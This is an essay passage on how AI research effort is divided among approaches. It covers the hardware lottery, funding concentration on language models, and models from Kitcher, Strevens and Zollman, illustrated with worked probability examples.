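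Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips and other AI accelerators, because programmers have tuned a small set of operations for those chips and capsules need different ones. Tools that generate code for new operations were unreliable. In one test with an ordinary convolution, an hour-long search still produced code that was eight times too slow. The best solution for capsules was to rebuild them out of standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

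Barham and Isard conclude that engineers are making old benchmarks run faster while making new ideas harder to explore. Their experience with capsule networks shows that a slow training run can be a misleading test of a design, though it doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on better chips. Suppose a new design needs half as many calculations as its rival, but existing chips run it at a tenth of the speed. It takes five times as long to train, although on suitable chips it would take half as long. Researchers can notice this if they report both the number of calculations and the running time.

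Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. It is also easy to blame the hardware for any failure. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for transformers could lead developers to neglect diffusion models for text, which might be better in the long run. But when Wang, He and colleagues compared how much compute the two methods needed to reach the same loss, diffusion models needed several times as much, a disadvantage that better chips would not remove.

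A good reply to this complaint is that hardware is part of a route, so a design that runs badly on all available chips is, for now, less feasible than one that runs well. A company that wants results in two years is right to take this into account. Telling an engineer in 1985 that neural networks needed a thousand times more computing power would not have helped, because the engineer had no way to get it.

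The reply is weaker over longer periods, because people can build new chips. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Investors want evidence that a design works before they pay for a new chip, but the design's inventors may need the chip to get that evidence. Hardware makers also prefer ideas that will stay in use for more than three years, which favours established designs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for coming hardware before it is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. Small experiments on slow but flexible processors could also provide some of the missing evidence.

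### Whether language models crowd out their rivals

Money and researchers, like chips, can favour an established design. In an article on the industry's enthusiasm for language models, Afifi-Sabet reports François Chollet's claim that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Nobody can establish that figure, because nobody knows when AGI would have arrived without that enthusiasm. The claim also assumes that language models are a detour, which their rapid progress on Chollet's own games has made harder to believe.

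Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, examine the decisions that made today's language models dominant. They suggest that commercial priorities have drawn attention away from smaller, specialised and hybrid systems. They also suggest that because the same people move between a few leading companies, those companies build similar designs and prefer small gains to riskier changes of method. Both suggestions are plausible, but Fletcher and Vu Khan label them hypotheses. Most of their "pathways not followed" concern issues like regulation, public computing and energy, not rival designs.

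They consider OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3's weights the company's most consequential missed opportunity, because an open model would have let more people experiment. That may be true, but greater openness would not necessarily have produced a wider range of designs. The open models that followed, such as Meta's LLaMA, were also transformers.

Alternatives to language models could also receive more money while their share of AI investment shrinks. Suppose investors spend $1 billion on AI and give 20%, or $200 million, to alternatives. If success with language models raises the total to $100 billion, alternatives get $2 billion even if their share falls to 2%.

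According to the news site Transformer, several leading researchers have left the big AI companies to pursue other approaches, which now have billions of dollars in funding. Most of the new companies work on world models or reinforcement learning, and at least one won't say what it is doing. The big companies are exploring alternatives too. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for very large models that simulate the world. Still, language models, the leading route, have far more money behind them. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Amazon alone committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024.

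So the alternatives have funding, but they may still lack experienced researchers and suitable chips, whose supply is harder to increase quickly. Even if language models crowd out other approaches, this is harmful only if those approaches would have used the resources better.

### Ten teams and two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that the best way for a scientific community to divide itself among competing methods can differ from the division that results when everyone picks the most promising method.

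Suppose ten teams can choose between two approaches. If n teams work on approach A, the chance that it succeeds is 0.6(1 − 0.5^n). For approach B, it is 0.3(1 − 0.5^n). A single team would have a 30% chance on A and a 15% chance on B, so each team has a good reason to prefer A. But if the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the teams do better together when some of them work on B:

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
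|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 66% |
| 8 | 2 | 69% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The tenth team on A raises A's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the other nine have already done nearly everything possible. The same team working alone on B raises the overall chance by about six points. Even if B could never have more than a 5% chance, the best plan would still put three teams on it, though this would raise the overall chance by only about one point. The gain would also shrink if a single obstacle could block both approaches.

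Clune made a similar argument about AI in 2019. He considered the manual path and AI-generating algorithms roughly equally promising, but most researchers were working on the manual path, so he wanted to move a substantial share of the effort to AI-generating algorithms. Each approach could also help the other. For example, if an algorithm produced many different minds, researchers might learn from them which parts are necessary and then build those parts by hand. The argument depends mainly on his estimate that the two approaches were about equally promising, and he was an advocate for one of them.

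### Credit for being first

Teams will spread out across approaches without being directed to if their own interests lead them to. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that giving all the credit to the first discoverer can have this effect. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so it makes sense to reward only the first. This gives researchers a reason to consider whether a less popular approach offers them a better chance of being first.

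Suppose, in Kitcher's example, that every team on the winning approach is equally likely to get the credit, and that if both approaches succeed, each is equally likely to succeed first. With all ten teams on A, each has a 6% chance of credit. A team that moves to B has more than a 10% chance, because it is the only team there. A second team also gains by moving, but a third would not, so eight teams end up on A and two on B. The overall chance of success is then 69%, close to the best possible.

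AI companies have a different incentive, because a company can make money from a good language model even if it was not the first to build one. This makes copying the leader less risky than trying something new. Strevens's argument therefore fits university researchers better than it fits the companies that do most of the large-scale work.

### When sharing results reduces variety

Teams can also abandon a good approach because they all saw the same bad results. Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His main example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most doctors gave up after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Researchers revived the theory in the 1980s and found that it was right.

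In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. In each round:

1. Every scientist tries the method that currently looks better to them.
2. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Everyone updates their estimates.

Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. In ten trials, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding four times or fewer and so looking worse. If everyone sees these results and drops the method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only a few colleagues see them, others keep trying it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often.

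He called this variety transient because the group must eventually agree. Scientists with strong initial opinions can preserve variety too, since a few bad results don't change their minds. But when scientists had both strong opinions and few connections, they kept using the worse method for too long.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested these findings over a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that fewer connections helped only when learning was hard because there were few scientists, the experiments were small and the methods differed little. Larger experiments make misleading results much rarer. With 1,000 trials, the chance that the new method in this example looks worse falls below 0.1%.

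AI researchers can repeat small experiments many times, so they lose little by sharing those results widely. A misleading result is a greater danger in the largest training runs, because developers can afford only a few. Giving a promising design a second large test is a better way to deal with this danger than keeping the first result secret.

### The case for concentration

Dividing the effort is a mistake if an approach needs most of the resources to have any chance. Suppose neither approach in Kitcher's example can succeed with fewer than eight teams. Six teams on A and four on B would then have no chance, whereas ten on A would still have a 60% chance. A large training run has this problem, because two half-sized runs can't show what a full-sized one would do.

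The advantage of splitting also depends on how quickly extra teams stop being useful. Suppose each team removes only 10% of the remaining gap to an approach's maximum chance, instead of half. The chance of success is then 0.6(1 − 0.9^n) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.9^n) for B. Ten teams on A have a 39% chance of success, while six on A and four on B have a 36% chance. The tenth team on A still adds more than it would on B, so moving it lowers the overall chance.

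Teams that share a design can also use one another's improvements. If ten teams each find a way to make training 10% more efficient, and the gains multiply, the shared design becomes 2.6 times as efficient (1.1^10). If the teams split evenly between two designs and no improvement carries over from one to the other, each design becomes only 1.6 times as efficient (1.1^5). In practice, gains overlap and some carry over, so the true difference is probably smaller.

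Clune gives another reason for concentrating effort. Building a mind from dozens of separate parts might take a very large team many years, in a project like the Apollo space programme. Universities and journals usually reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, and even the large AI companies mostly worked this way in 2019. A field can therefore have many small projects but no one who will put the parts together.

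These arguments apply mainly to the late, expensive stages of research. A funder with $100 million could spend $90 million on one large training run and still give 20 small teams $500,000 each to test other designs. Adding that $10 million to the large run would enlarge it by only a ninth. The funder could then pay for a larger test of any small team's design that improved faster with scale than the leading design.
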